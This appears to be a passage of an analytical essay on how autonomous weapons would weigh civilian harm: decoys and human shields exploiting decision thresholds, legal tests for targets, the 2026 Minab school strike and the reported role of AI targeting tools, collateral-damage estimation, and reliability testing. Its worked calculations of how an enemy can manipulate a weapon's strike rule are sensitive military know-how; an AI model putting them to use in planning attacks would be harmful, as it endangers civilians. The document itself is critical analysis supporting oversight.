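In the launcher example, the threshold was 0.59 if the weapon could wait and 0.30 if it could only strike or leave. A p of 0.61 justifies a strike in both versions, and a p of 0.28 justifies it in neither. The detector is as good as before, but the enemy has changed the weapon's decision by building plywood decoys. It can do this because the number of decoys is an input to the rule and the enemy controls that number.

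The enemy can choose which mistake the weapon makes by changing the number of decoys. If the weapon cannot wait, three decoys per launcher keep p just above the threshold, so the weapon keeps firing and wastes about two shots in three. Four decoys per launcher push p below the threshold, so the weapon stops firing and the real launchers are safe.

This assumes that the weapon uses the correct number of decoys per launcher. If it still uses one when there are four, it will calculate p as 0.61 and fire. In 100 such strikes, about 72 would hit decoys, killing about 215 bystanders without destroying a launcher. The 100 strikes would kill about 357 people, including launcher crews and bystanders near real launchers, whereas waiting each time would have led to about 201 deaths.

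A better detector helps, but the enemy can offset the gain with more decoys. If engineers cut the share of decoys that it flags as real from 60% to 20%, the enemy needs three times as many decoys to get the same p. That may be affordable if a decoy costs a few hundred pounds and a launcher costs millions. Taking a second look with the same camera may add very little, since a replica that looked real the first time will probably look real again. A different kind of sensor is more useful. A thermal sensor, for example, can detect that a wooden launcher has no warm engine, although the enemy can counter this by putting a heater inside.

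### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Serbian forces made fake artillery out of logs and old truck wheels, and stretched plastic sheeting across a river to imitate a bridge. *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Barry and Thomas, 2000), a Newsweek investigation, described these decoys and reported that NATO aircraft had "destroyed" the fake bridge many times.

How much equipment the campaign destroyed is still disputed. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, announced in September 1999 that the alliance had hit 93 tanks. According to Barry and Thomas, an earlier US Air Force investigation had found only 14 destroyed tanks, and evidence for just 58 of the 744 strikes NATO had counted as confirmed. The higher figure was based on wreckage and other evidence, such as cockpit video and satellite images. The lower figure is probably too low because the Serbs could tow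 wrecks away.

Neither figure shows how many of the missing tanks were decoys, because some pilots may have missed or hit the same tank twice. A designer could not use this record to estimate the ratio of decoys to real tanks for Bayes' rule, even though NATO controlled the ground afterwards and could send people to look. An army that is still fighting would find that ratio harder to estimate.

In Ukraine, both sides have used decoys on a large scale. Hudson (2022) reported in the Washington Post's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* that, according to Ukrainian officials, wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had an interest in making the Russians look foolish, so the figure may be too high. But an American diplomat also told Hudson that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the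 United States had sent, which suggests that either the replicas deceived Russian forces or Russia's reports were misleading.

Russia has sent cheap unarmed drones alongside its armed ones to exhaust Ukrainian air defences. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military electronics, estimated in late 2024 that decoys made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine. Shooting at every drone may still be sensible. A mistaken shot at a drone over open country wastes ammunition, whereas a mistaken strike on the vehicle in the launcher example kills three people, so a much lower p can justify firing at the drone.

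### When the enemy knows the rule

An enemy who knows that a weapon weighs civilian deaths can place civilians near its targets. In the simplest version of the launcher example, each bystander raises the strike threshold by 0.10, so it is 0.30 with three bystanders and 0.70 with seven. With ten, the weapon never fires, even if the vehicle is certain to be a launcher, because a strike would kill as many people as it saved. The limit is still ten bystanders when the weapon also has the option to wait.

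The enemy breaks the law by doing this, but the attacker still has duties to the civilians, so a designer cannot leave the civilians out of the calculation.

The designer could instead have the weapon strike anyway, hoping that the enemy will stop using shields once they no longer work. Suppose the enemy surrounds a real launcher with 15 civilians. Holding fire leads to 12 deaths and striking leads to 17, counting the crew of two. If the enemy stopped using shields and only the usual three bystanders were there, a strike would kill five. Striking regardless therefore saves lives only if it deters the enemy in more than five cases out of 12, or about 42%. An enemy who wants pictures of dead civilians may not be deterred at all. A weapon that judges each attack separately also cannot make the threat credible, because whenever it finds 15 civilians around a launcher, it will calculate that holding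 fire is better.

Constraints are no harder to exploit. A ban on aiming at civilians does not forbid the strike, since the weapon would be aiming at the launcher. A ban on excessive harm forbids it once too many civilians would be harmed, and the enemy can try to find out how many that is. The British rule of "zero expectation of civilian casualties" forbids it if even one casualty is expected, so the strictest rule is also the easiest to exploit. An army may reasonably accept this weakness to protect the many civilians who are near a target by accident, but a proposer should account for it when estimating how many lives the weapon will save.

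Imitating protected objects has a different effect, because it can lead the weapon to attack genuine ones. Suppose some launchers travel in vans marked with a red cross, and let p be the probability that a marked van is a launcher. A strike on a real ambulance kills three people, a strike on a disguised launcher kills its crew of two, and a disguised launcher left alone kills 12. With no bystanders and no option to wait, striking causes an expected 3(1 − p) + 2p deaths and not striking causes 12p. The rule therefore favours striking once p exceeds 3 ÷ 13, or about 0.23, when roughly three-quarters of marked vans are still genuine ambulances.

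A ban on attacking anything with a red cross would protect both real ambulances and disguised launchers. The law does remove protection from medical vehicles that an army uses to harm its enemy, but generally only after the army ignores a warning. Giving that warning and judging the response would be hard for a drone. The ban should probably be absolute for the weapon, with any exception left to a person, even though some disguised launchers would escape in the meantime.

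A more complete welfare calculation might reach the same result, because it would count the wounded who would die later if both sides stopped respecting the red cross. But somebody would have to estimate the number of those deaths without help from the weapon's sensors.

### People whose status can change

Although a launcher remains a launcher while the weapon approaches, a person can stop being a lawful target in the last few seconds before impact. *Targeting people* (2019), by Maya Brehm for Article 36, sets out the rules. Soldiers are protected once they clearly express an intention to surrender, or once wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave them defenceless. Civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting, but only for as long as they do so. If it is doubtful whether someone is a legitimate target, the attacker must presume that the person is protected.

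The presumption conflicts with a low strike threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, a welfare-maximising rule would sometimes fire at a person who was probably a civilian. The law does not express doubt as a number, so a lawyer cannot say whether a probability of 0.90 or 0.99 would be enough, but it is very hard to see how 0.35 could be. A reviewer should therefore ask for a minimum probability of correct identification that applies regardless of the result of the welfare calculation.

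Brehm doubts that software can represent these categories at all. Detecting a gun, even together with clothing, gestures, height and location, does not show that the person carrying it is a lawful target. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard his sheep, and a woman on a roof with a phone may be directing mortar fire or calling her sister. Lawyers also dispute what counts as direct participation in hostilities, and sensor data cannot resolve that legal question.

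Even when nobody is trying to deceive, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter depends on the proportion of fighters among the people present. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. If 2% of the people in a village are fighters, then out of 1,000 people it flags 18 fighters and 49 civilians, so the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is only 0.27. In a trench where 90% of the people are fighters, the probability is above 0.99. The trench result therefore does not support using the weapon in the village.

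An army could respond by clearing civilians from an area and letting the weapon attack anyone who remains. Brehm warns that such "work-arounds" shift the burden of proof. People still there, who might be too old or ill to leave, would in effect have to show that they were not targets, although the law requires the attacker to establish that they are.

A constraint sacrifices least when it protects soldiers who surrender. A soldier who raises his hands may be pretending, but a drone has no life to protect, so it can keep its distance and call for people to collect the prisoner. The harder problem is recognising surrender when the soldier is lying face down or is too badly hurt to signal. A high p from a minute earlier is no use then, so the weapon would have to keep checking until impact and still be able to turn away.

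### The school in Minab

An identification can also be wrong because it is out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026) relays a preliminary military inquiry's finding that officers at US Central Command had generated the strike coordinates from outdated intelligence. People chose the location in this case, but many autonomous weapons would depend on the same kind of stored information.

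The fullest reconstruction is Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. The building once belonged to the base, but the Iranians fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade before the strike. The campaign group Drone Wars UK adds in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that satellite images clearly showed painted walls and sports facilities.

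The monitoring group Airwars puts the number of dead between 157 and 168. It identified 157 of them by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. Two American officials described the military's own preliminary finding to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). News reports identify the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump nevertheless said in late June, "I don't think it was us."

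Part of the military apparently had the right information. An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed the targets did not know. Officers are expected to check older records against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, so they should have had a chance to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". These sources are anonymous, but their account fits the rest of the evidence.

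A welfare-maximising rule would probably have approved the strike too, because its weights could not have corrected a false estimate, as in Mosul. A constraint against attacking schools might also have failed, because it would depend on a list of protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the staff knew the no-strike list was out of date. Cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then stopped the office's work on updating it.

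Even a small error rate can lead to many mistaken strikes when an army attacks quickly. Suppose one in 200 buildings on a target list changes use each year and nobody updates the list. After ten years, about 5% of the records are wrong, and an army that struck 1,000 targets from the list in a day would hit about 49 buildings whose use had changed. A designer could lower p as a record ages, or program the weapon not to strike any target without a recent image from a separate source. The weapon's camera might also detect a playground, but only if somebody had programmed the weapon to check whether its coordinates still marked a valid target.

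It is less clear how far AI contributed to the mistake. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets, to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor cites media reports, sourced to American officials, that attribute the mistake to over-reliance on AI, the old intelligence and ignored warnings. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm researcher, told O'Connor that such deaths had often resulted from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

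Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Drone Wars UK. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that the company also says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The statement about responsibility fits what is publicly known about the coordinates, but it does not show whether the way Maven presented old records made people less likely to question them.

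The New York Times reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). The headline of a report by the Russian broadcaster RT, *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, implies that AI was used in the bombing, which Amodei had not confirmed.

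The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not released them by 26 November 2026. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent, 2026). They publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, DeCamp (2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

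There is still no official public account of how many munitions hit the school, who saw the warnings about old intelligence, or what Maven showed the people who approved the target.

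## Estimating collateral harm and the effects of hitting dual-use objects

After a weapon has correctly identified a building as a power station from up-to-date records, its operators still need to know whether the station is a lawful target at that moment and how many civilians an attack would harm. It is difficult to estimate how many civilians the explosion would harm, and much harder to estimate how many would fall ill weeks later because the water pumps had stopped.

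### When an object becomes a military objective

Additional Protocol I sets a test with two parts. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object can make its contribution in four ways:

- by its nature, as a tank, a warship or a military radar does;
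- by its location, like a hill that one side needs to hold;
- by its purpose, meaning its intended future use, like a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross;
- by its use, like a hotel where troops are staying.

Anything that fails either part of the test is a civilian object. For example, once an army headquarters has switched from a city's power station to its own generators, destroying the station may offer no definite advantage. If the station passes the test, it is a military objective even though it also supplies a hospital. The law has no intermediate category for dual-use objects, so the attacker has to consider the patients when judging proportionality and taking precautions.

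A machine can apply this test much more easily to some objects than to others. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains why in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A tank's contribution to the fighting varies little from day to day. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front contributes only during the trip, and a weapon sent to find converted utility trucks could easily hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians. Purpose is harder still to assess, because somebody has to work out what the enemy intends. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the law presumes that it is civilian.

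Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares two Israeli weapons that recognise targets differently. The Harpy flies to an area chosen by its operators, searches for radar signals and dives on any that match its library of hostile air-defence radars. The signal is the feature that defines this class of target, and the Harpy breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, compares its camera images with features it has learned for a type of target. Sari points out that these learned features only stand in for the legally relevant ones, so the weapon's reliability depends on how closely the two correspond.

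A dual-use object may have no visible feature that shows whether the military uses it. A power station looks the same from the air whether its electricity goes to a headquarters or a maternity ward. Similarly, the propane tanks that a Russian drone reportedly targeted at the Zaporizhzhia gas station have a recognisable shape, but it does not show whether soldiers or families will burn the gas. If Ukrainian forces did not depend on that gas station, the tanks were civilian objects, even if the drone recognised them correctly.

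Sari also argues that nobody can judge whether an attack is proportionate until a human or the weapon has chosen a particular target, because the harm depends on what is around that target. If the weapon chooses, the judgement has to come after launch. A human could make that judgement, but this would be slow. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make it. Engineers could instead program the weapon to break off any attack that might harm civilians, but this would make it much less useful.

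The ICRC holds that the people who launch the weapon must assess every possible strike beforehand, which is realistic only with tight limits on targets, area and time. Sari replies that if machines may never perform any part of a legal assessment, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. This disagreement matters less for a power station than for a missile launcher, because a power station does not move, so staff can study it for weeks before an attack.

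### What the estimate covers

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes in detail how staff estimate collateral damage. American commanders now use a newer, classified version, according to Defense Daily.

The analyst needs the outline of the target, the type of weapon and a map of the civilian buildings and protected sites nearby. For each weapon, tables give a radius that combines the reach of its main effects, such as blast and fragments, with its expected aiming error. The analyst marks that distance around the target. If nothing civilian lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next of five levels. Later levels use more detailed information and place more restrictions on how the crew may deliver the weapon. The fifth level estimates casualties from tables of population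 density and includes a procedure for working out what share of a large dual-use facility a strike would affect.

People can still be hurt when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the method accepts up to a 10% chance of a serious wound for an unprotected person standing in the open. If 50 people stood just outside the radius, each with a risk just under that limit, nearly five would be seriously wounded on average. Entering "low" as zero in a welfare calculation would therefore understate the expected harm.

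The method also leaves out several kinds of harm altogether:

- harm from weapons that malfunction or go astray for unknown reasons;
- harm to people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passing drivers and pedestrians;
- harm from secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off hidden ammunition.

In *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, Voss (2025) lists unseen civilians and secondary explosions, as in the Mosul strike, and mistaken identification among the causes of civilian deaths. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not require an estimate of collateral harm for tank guns, machine guns or many of the smaller weapons that aircraft fire directly at a target. A reviewer should check whether a small armed drone falls under a similar exemption.

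For some targets, the method also includes specialist estimates of harm beyond the explosion, such as how far toxic chemicals would spread or how many people would die in a flood if a strike broke a dam. But the five levels mainly cover the weapon's effects on its surroundings, so a low result does not show that a hospital 30 km away that depends on the same power line would be unaffected.

The method is still useful to a commander, who can see a low estimate and hold fire anyway because it is market day. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its own method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". If a weapon enters the estimate directly into a calculation, nobody can make that kind of correction at the time, so someone has to add the missing harm beforehand.

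### Checking predictions against deaths

No published study seems to have compared the deaths predicted for a set of strikes with the deaths recorded afterwards. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using analysis of past strikes. A critic quoted in the same coverage argued that better checks would let commanders carry out strikes they now avoid needlessly where the method overestimates harm, and let the military recalibrate it where it underestimates harm. To check the method, investigators would need a prediction recorded before each strike and a count made afterwards by people who tried to find the dead.

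A welfare-maximising weapon needs this check even more than a human planner does, because a rule that picks the option with the lowest predicted harm tends to pick options whose predicted harm is too low.

Suppose a weapon can choose between two attacks, each of which would kill four people. For each attack, it is independently and equally likely to predict two deaths or six. It chooses the attack with the lower prediction. At least one prediction is two in three cases out of four, so the average prediction for the chosen attack is three deaths, although four people die. With ten such attacks to choose from, the average prediction falls to about two, half the true number. The estimates are right on average across all the attacks considered, but too low for the ones chosen. A reviewer should therefore check the accuracy of the predictions for the attacks that the rule selected, rather than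 for every attack it considered.

### Iraq's electricity in 1991

In early 1991, the American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait flew 215 sorties against 28 key points in Iraq's electricity system. *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* (Gellman, 1991), a Washington Post investigation, found that the Iraqis had shut down the rest of the national grid within a week. A Harvard public health team visited most of the country's 20 generating plants and said the bombing had damaged or destroyed 17, including 11 that were total losses. Nearly four months after the war, Iraq could generate only 20–25% as much electricity as before it.

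The planners gave Gellman military reasons for these attacks. Iraq's air defences and its communications with the army in Kuwait needed electricity, which Iraq could not stockpile or fully replace with backup generators. But some planners also said they wanted to increase the pressure of sanctions, encourage Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein and make his government depend on foreign help for repairs after the war.

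These later aims do not seem to count as a definite *military* advantage. A welfare-maximising rule would still give them weight if they led to a better result, such as the early fall of a dictator. It could therefore give a reason to make civilians suffer as a means to that end, which Dill and Shue's rules for limiting killing would forbid.

The military benefit is also uncertain. Robert Pape, a historian of air power, told Gellman that destroying industry takes a long time to weaken an army but harms civilians immediately, because governments sacrifice civilian needs first. The coalition had planned for only 30 days of bombing. Dick Cheney, then the defence secretary, believed that many Americans would not have come home if the coalition had not hit strategic targets hard. But he meant strategic targets in general, and the Pentagon declined to explain the military relevance of the 28 electrical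 ones.

The bombing itself killed relatively few civilians for a campaign of this size. *The Wages of War* reports that the demographer Beth Osborne Daponte used eyewitness reports collected by Human Rights Watch and official Iraqi records to estimate that the war directly killed 3,664 civilians. The loss of electricity did further harm. Hospitals went without power, water purification broke down and sewage contaminated the water supply, according to a study reposted by the Danish Peace Academy. The Harvard team found "epidemic" levels of cholera and typhoid.

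Nobody knows how many people died as a result. The study reposted by the Danish Peace Academy cites 70,000, a figure William Arkin of Greenpeace (not the roboticist Ronald Arkin) also used. The Harvard team projected a much higher number in May 1991. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts two later estimates of child deaths, by Mason and colleagues and by Blacker and colleagues.

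| Source of the figure | Deaths counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Daponte | Civilians killed directly by the war | 3,664 |
| Report used by William Arkin | Deaths attributed to the lack of electricity | 70,000 |
| Harvard team (projection) | Children under five, over the following year, from delayed effects of the bombing | At least 170,000 |
| Mason and colleagues | Extra deaths of children under five, 1991–96 | No more than 68,000 |
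| Blacker and colleagues | Deaths of children under five from the war and sanctions, 1991–98 | 380,000–480,000 |

These figures cover different people, periods and causes, but that does not explain all of the disagreement. The Harvard figure was a forecast for a single year. If Mason and colleagues are right that at most 68,000 extra children died in six years, it was at least two and a half times too high. Blacker and colleagues attribute the gap between the two later estimates to different data and assumptions. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the survey behind the highest estimates of child deaths.

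It is also very difficult to separate the effects of the bombing from those of everything else that was happening to Iraq. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* reports that real GDP per head had already fallen by 57% between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran, and that money for health care may have fallen by 90% under sanctions in the 1990s. Suppose a child died of dirty water in 1993 because bombs had cut the power to a pumping station and sanctions had kept out the spare parts. Both causes were necessary, and there is no obvious way to divide the death between them.

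*A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* (2016) also notes that estimates for the Gulf War vary widely, and its analysis stops before the cumulative effects of sanctions. *Public health, conflict and human rights* (2007) argues that most studies greatly underestimate the human cost of war because they miss indirect and long-term effects. So some estimates are probably too high and others too low.

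Even so, the delayed deaths probably outnumbered the direct ones. If the figure of 70,000 were ten times too high, the true number would still be almost twice Daponte's total for civilians killed directly. The coalition took care to limit direct harm. For example, it declined to bomb an Iraqi fighter jet parked outside an ancient mosque. Its critics argued that the same reasoning should have protected power plants that served hospitals and water treatment works.

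### How far ahead to count

In a hypothetical case, striking a power station kills six people at once and one more for each day the power is off. Cutting the power also disrupts an enemy headquarters, which saves 20 people on the first day and another 30 over the rest of the month. After that, the headquarters has generators and the strike saves nobody else. The power stays off for a year, and the decision rule weighs every death equally.

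| Period counted (all figures invented) | Deaths caused by the strike | Deaths prevented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 7 | 20 | Strike |
| One month (30 days) | 36 | 50 | Strike |
| One year | 371 | 50 | Do not strike |

The verdict changes after 44 days, so if engineers could restore the power sooner than that, striking would be better even over a full year. The decision therefore depends on the repair time, which no sensor on the weapon can measure. In Iraq, American analysts expected repairs to take about a year where bombs hit transformers or switching yards, and about five years where they hit the main generator halls. Those estimates assumed Western help, which the coalition intended to use as a bargaining tool, so the repair time also depended on the attacker's policy.

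A proposer could reverse the verdict again by predicting that the blackout might end the war early. If an early end would save 1,000 lives, a 33% chance of it would justify the strike when its effects are counted over a year. Some planners made the same sort of guess about an enemy's will to fight in 1991, when they hoped that bombing would force Saddam Hussein out of Kuwait without a ground war.

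Estimating the harm of each strike separately can miss their combined harm, even if the rule looks a year ahead. Suppose a city has five power stations and needs any three to avoid a blackout, so the blackout starts when a third station is destroyed. If five weapons each target a different station and calculate the harm at the same moment, treating the other four stations as intact, all five may find that their strike would cause no blackout and attack. To prevent this, their designers would have to make the weapons share their plans, or have one person approve all attacks on the power system.

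Counting harm over a short period leaves out most of it, but a longer period requires forecasts that nobody can check in time. The weapon may have made hundreds of similar decisions before researchers know how many people a blackout killed. Decades later, researchers still disagreed about how many people had died this way in Iraq.

### Using limits instead of forecasts

One reply is that the forecast only has to be accurate enough to show which option is better. In the invented example, not striking is better over a year if the blackout kills more than 44 people, so the forecast of 365 deaths could be eight times too high without changing which option is better.

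In March 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations in the winter of 2022–23. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the targets were civilian objects and that, even if some were military objectives, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. An arrest warrant requires much less proof than a conviction, but these warrants suggest that a court can assess some attacks on power infrastructure without determining the exact number of deaths.

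When the forecast is less clear, a designer could set a bound that allows the strike only if it still looks better than not striking under a pessimistic estimate. Suppose the power will be off for either a month or a year, and nobody knows which. The bound forbids the strike, so 14 more people die if the power would have come back after a month, and 321 fewer die if it would have stayed off for a year. On these figures, a rule without the bound would do better only if there were good reason to put the chance of a quick repair above about 96%.

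A default prohibition is simpler than a bound, which still requires someone to decide what counts as pessimistic. In August 2026, the ICRC urged governments to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This would remove power stations, bridges and propane tanks from the weapon's list of permitted targets. It would also make long-term forecasts less important, because few civilians depend on a battle tank or an air-defence radar for their water. But it would not remove the need to estimate direct harm, since a battle tank can be parked beside a clinic.

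Limits can also be useful because they force people to discuss the harm. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch made this argument to Defense Daily, calling the American casualty cut-off values a "forcing mechanism". If a strike on a substation would exceed a limit, for example, someone has to explain why it should be an exception.

Limits have drawbacks. They sometimes forbid attacks that would save lives, and they give the enemy a reason to move its military communications onto the civilian grid, where autonomous weapons could not attack the power supply. For power stations, these drawbacks are probably small, because a person could still order an attack with an ordinary weapon. The main argument for autonomous weapons, that they can act faster than people, is weak here because a power station does not move, so there is usually time to ask engineers how long repairs would take and which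 hospitals have generators.

A default prohibition could do much more harm when the target is a bridge that an armoured column will reach in three minutes. If the radio link has failed, the drone would have to let the column cross, even if destroying the bridge would harm no civilians and stop an attack on a town.

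## Testing the rule in trials and simulations

Before letting a drone decide alone whether to destroy that bridge, a commander would want to know how often it makes such decisions badly. Trials can measure this rate, but the result means little until somebody has defined a bad decision.

### What counts as a failure

In the launcher example with the option of waiting, the weapon should strike at once only if p, the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, exceeds 0.59. Testers can ask three separate questions.

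1. Does the weapon perceive the scene correctly? The testers parked the vehicles and put out the dummies that stand in for bystanders, so they can compare its estimates with the truth.
2. Does it compute the rule correctly? Given a p of 0.5 and three bystanders, it should wait. Anyone with a calculator can check this, and a computer can check millions of cases overnight.
3. Is the rule's answer right? Here the testers have no agreed answer key, because experts disagree widely about how many civilian deaths a target can justify. If the weapon bombs a headquarters at an expected cost of 200 lives, a tester who marks the decision right or wrong is taking some experts' side against others.

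A weapon can do well on the first two questions and still hit many harmless vehicles. Suppose it correctly estimates p as 0.62 and strikes, as the rule requires. In 38 of every 100 such cases, the vehicle is not a launcher. If testers count every strike on a harmless vehicle as wrongful, a weapon that often fires at p = 0.62 will have a high failure rate even if its software has no faults. If they count only strikes that the rule did not call for, none of these 38 is wrongful.

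A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report almost no failures to officials who assumed the first definition. The figures below use the first definition because it is closer to what the law protects and to what the people in the vehicles would care about, though the second is useful for finding software faults.

Testers can learn something about the third question even without knowing the right decision in every case. Almost everyone agrees on some cases, such as a soldier with his hands up or a working hospital with no fighters in it. Testers can also check for consistency. Adding a bystander or changing the bystanders' ethnicity, with everything else the same, should never change the decision from holding fire to striking. A rule that fails such a test is wrong whatever the correct weights are. But a rule that counts each bystander once and a rule that counts each three times could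 both pass, so testers can use these tests to eliminate bad rules but not to choose between plausible ones.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no wrongful strikes. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a wrongful strike, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

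| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

At 20 trials a day, 3,000 trials take five months and 30,000 take about four years.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. Even a good weapon can fail the test by bad luck. One with a true rate of one in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of at least one wrongful strike in 3,000 trials. The manufacturer may then be tempted to change something trivial and start again. But a weapon with a true rate of one in 1,000, which ought to fail, has a 5% chance of a clean run on each attempt and a 64% chance of at least one in 20 attempts. A reviewer should ask for the results of every run, including those the manufacturer abandoned.

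The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the weapon's actual use. Testers could reach 3,000 trials by flying the weapon past 30 vehicles 100 times each. If its mistakes depend mostly on the vehicle, this is closer to 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about one in 10. Or testers might run 2,700 trials in open country and 300 in towns. If the army then uses the weapon only in towns, only the 300 town trials count, and the bound is one in 100.

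The measured error rate also depends on what testers count as one trial. A drone might encounter 500 civilian vehicles on a single flight. If it wrongly attacks one in 10,000 of them, about 5% of flights will include a wrongful strike. Keeping that below one flight in 1,000 would require a rate of about one in 500,000 vehicles, and showing this would take 1.5 million sightings without a wrongful attack.

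Some systems need to be more reliable than testing can establish. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argued this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) about software such as aircraft controls, which may need to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

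An autonomous weapon is easier to test in one respect, because it makes far fewer decisions than an autopilot, which may process ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers could in theory show the same reliability in about 1.3 years for a program that handles one input a day. But they add that someone must also check whether each answer was correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. A tester can check the answer quickly for a parked lorry, but probably not for a crowd in which some people may be fighters.

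### When the software changes

A record of trials without failure applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Butler and Finelli treat each repaired program as a new one, so if engineers fix a fault after 2,900 clean trials, the cautious course is to restart the count from zero.

Engineers sometimes try to save time by extrapolating from the effects of earlier repairs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running it. The method might help a manufacturer predict when a weapon will reach one failure in 1,000, but it would not replace the clean trials needed to confirm the prediction.

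Designers could also require two separately written programs to agree before the weapon fires. If each misidentifies one harmless vehicle in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same vehicle only once in a million. But mistakes are often related. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Two recognition systems trained on similar pictures would probably share mistakes as well. Testers would then have to measure how often the two fail together, and showing that this happens less than once in a million cases takes three million trials without a joint failure.

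In Omand's proposal, commanders can also change the weights. Suppose the weapon passes its trials with each bystander counted three times, a weight at which it strikes only when p is above 0.97. If a commander then lowers the weight to one, the threshold falls to 0.59. The code is the same, but the weapon will now fire at many vehicles when it would previously have waited, and some of them will be harmless. Its clean trial record no longer applies, because the trials used the old weight.

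If separate software multiplies the estimates by the weights, testers don't need to repeat the flights when the weights change. They can apply the new weights to the estimates recorded in earlier trials and count how many trials would have ended in a wrongful strike. This works as long as the weapon's first decision does not affect what its sensors record next. If a single trained network takes in both the pictures and the weights, its estimates may change with the weights, and testers would have to run the network again for every setting a commander could choose.

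### Field trials, simulation and adversarial teams

No single method of testing suits all three questions.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Field trials | Perception with real sensors, weather and vehicles | Slow, expensive and too dangerous for some cases |
| Simulation | The calculation, and rare events | Leaves out whatever its designers did not think of |
| Adversarial teams | Decoys, disguises and jamming | Do not give a failure rate |
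| Written scenarios | Gaps in the rule and disagreements about its answers | Do not test the sensors |

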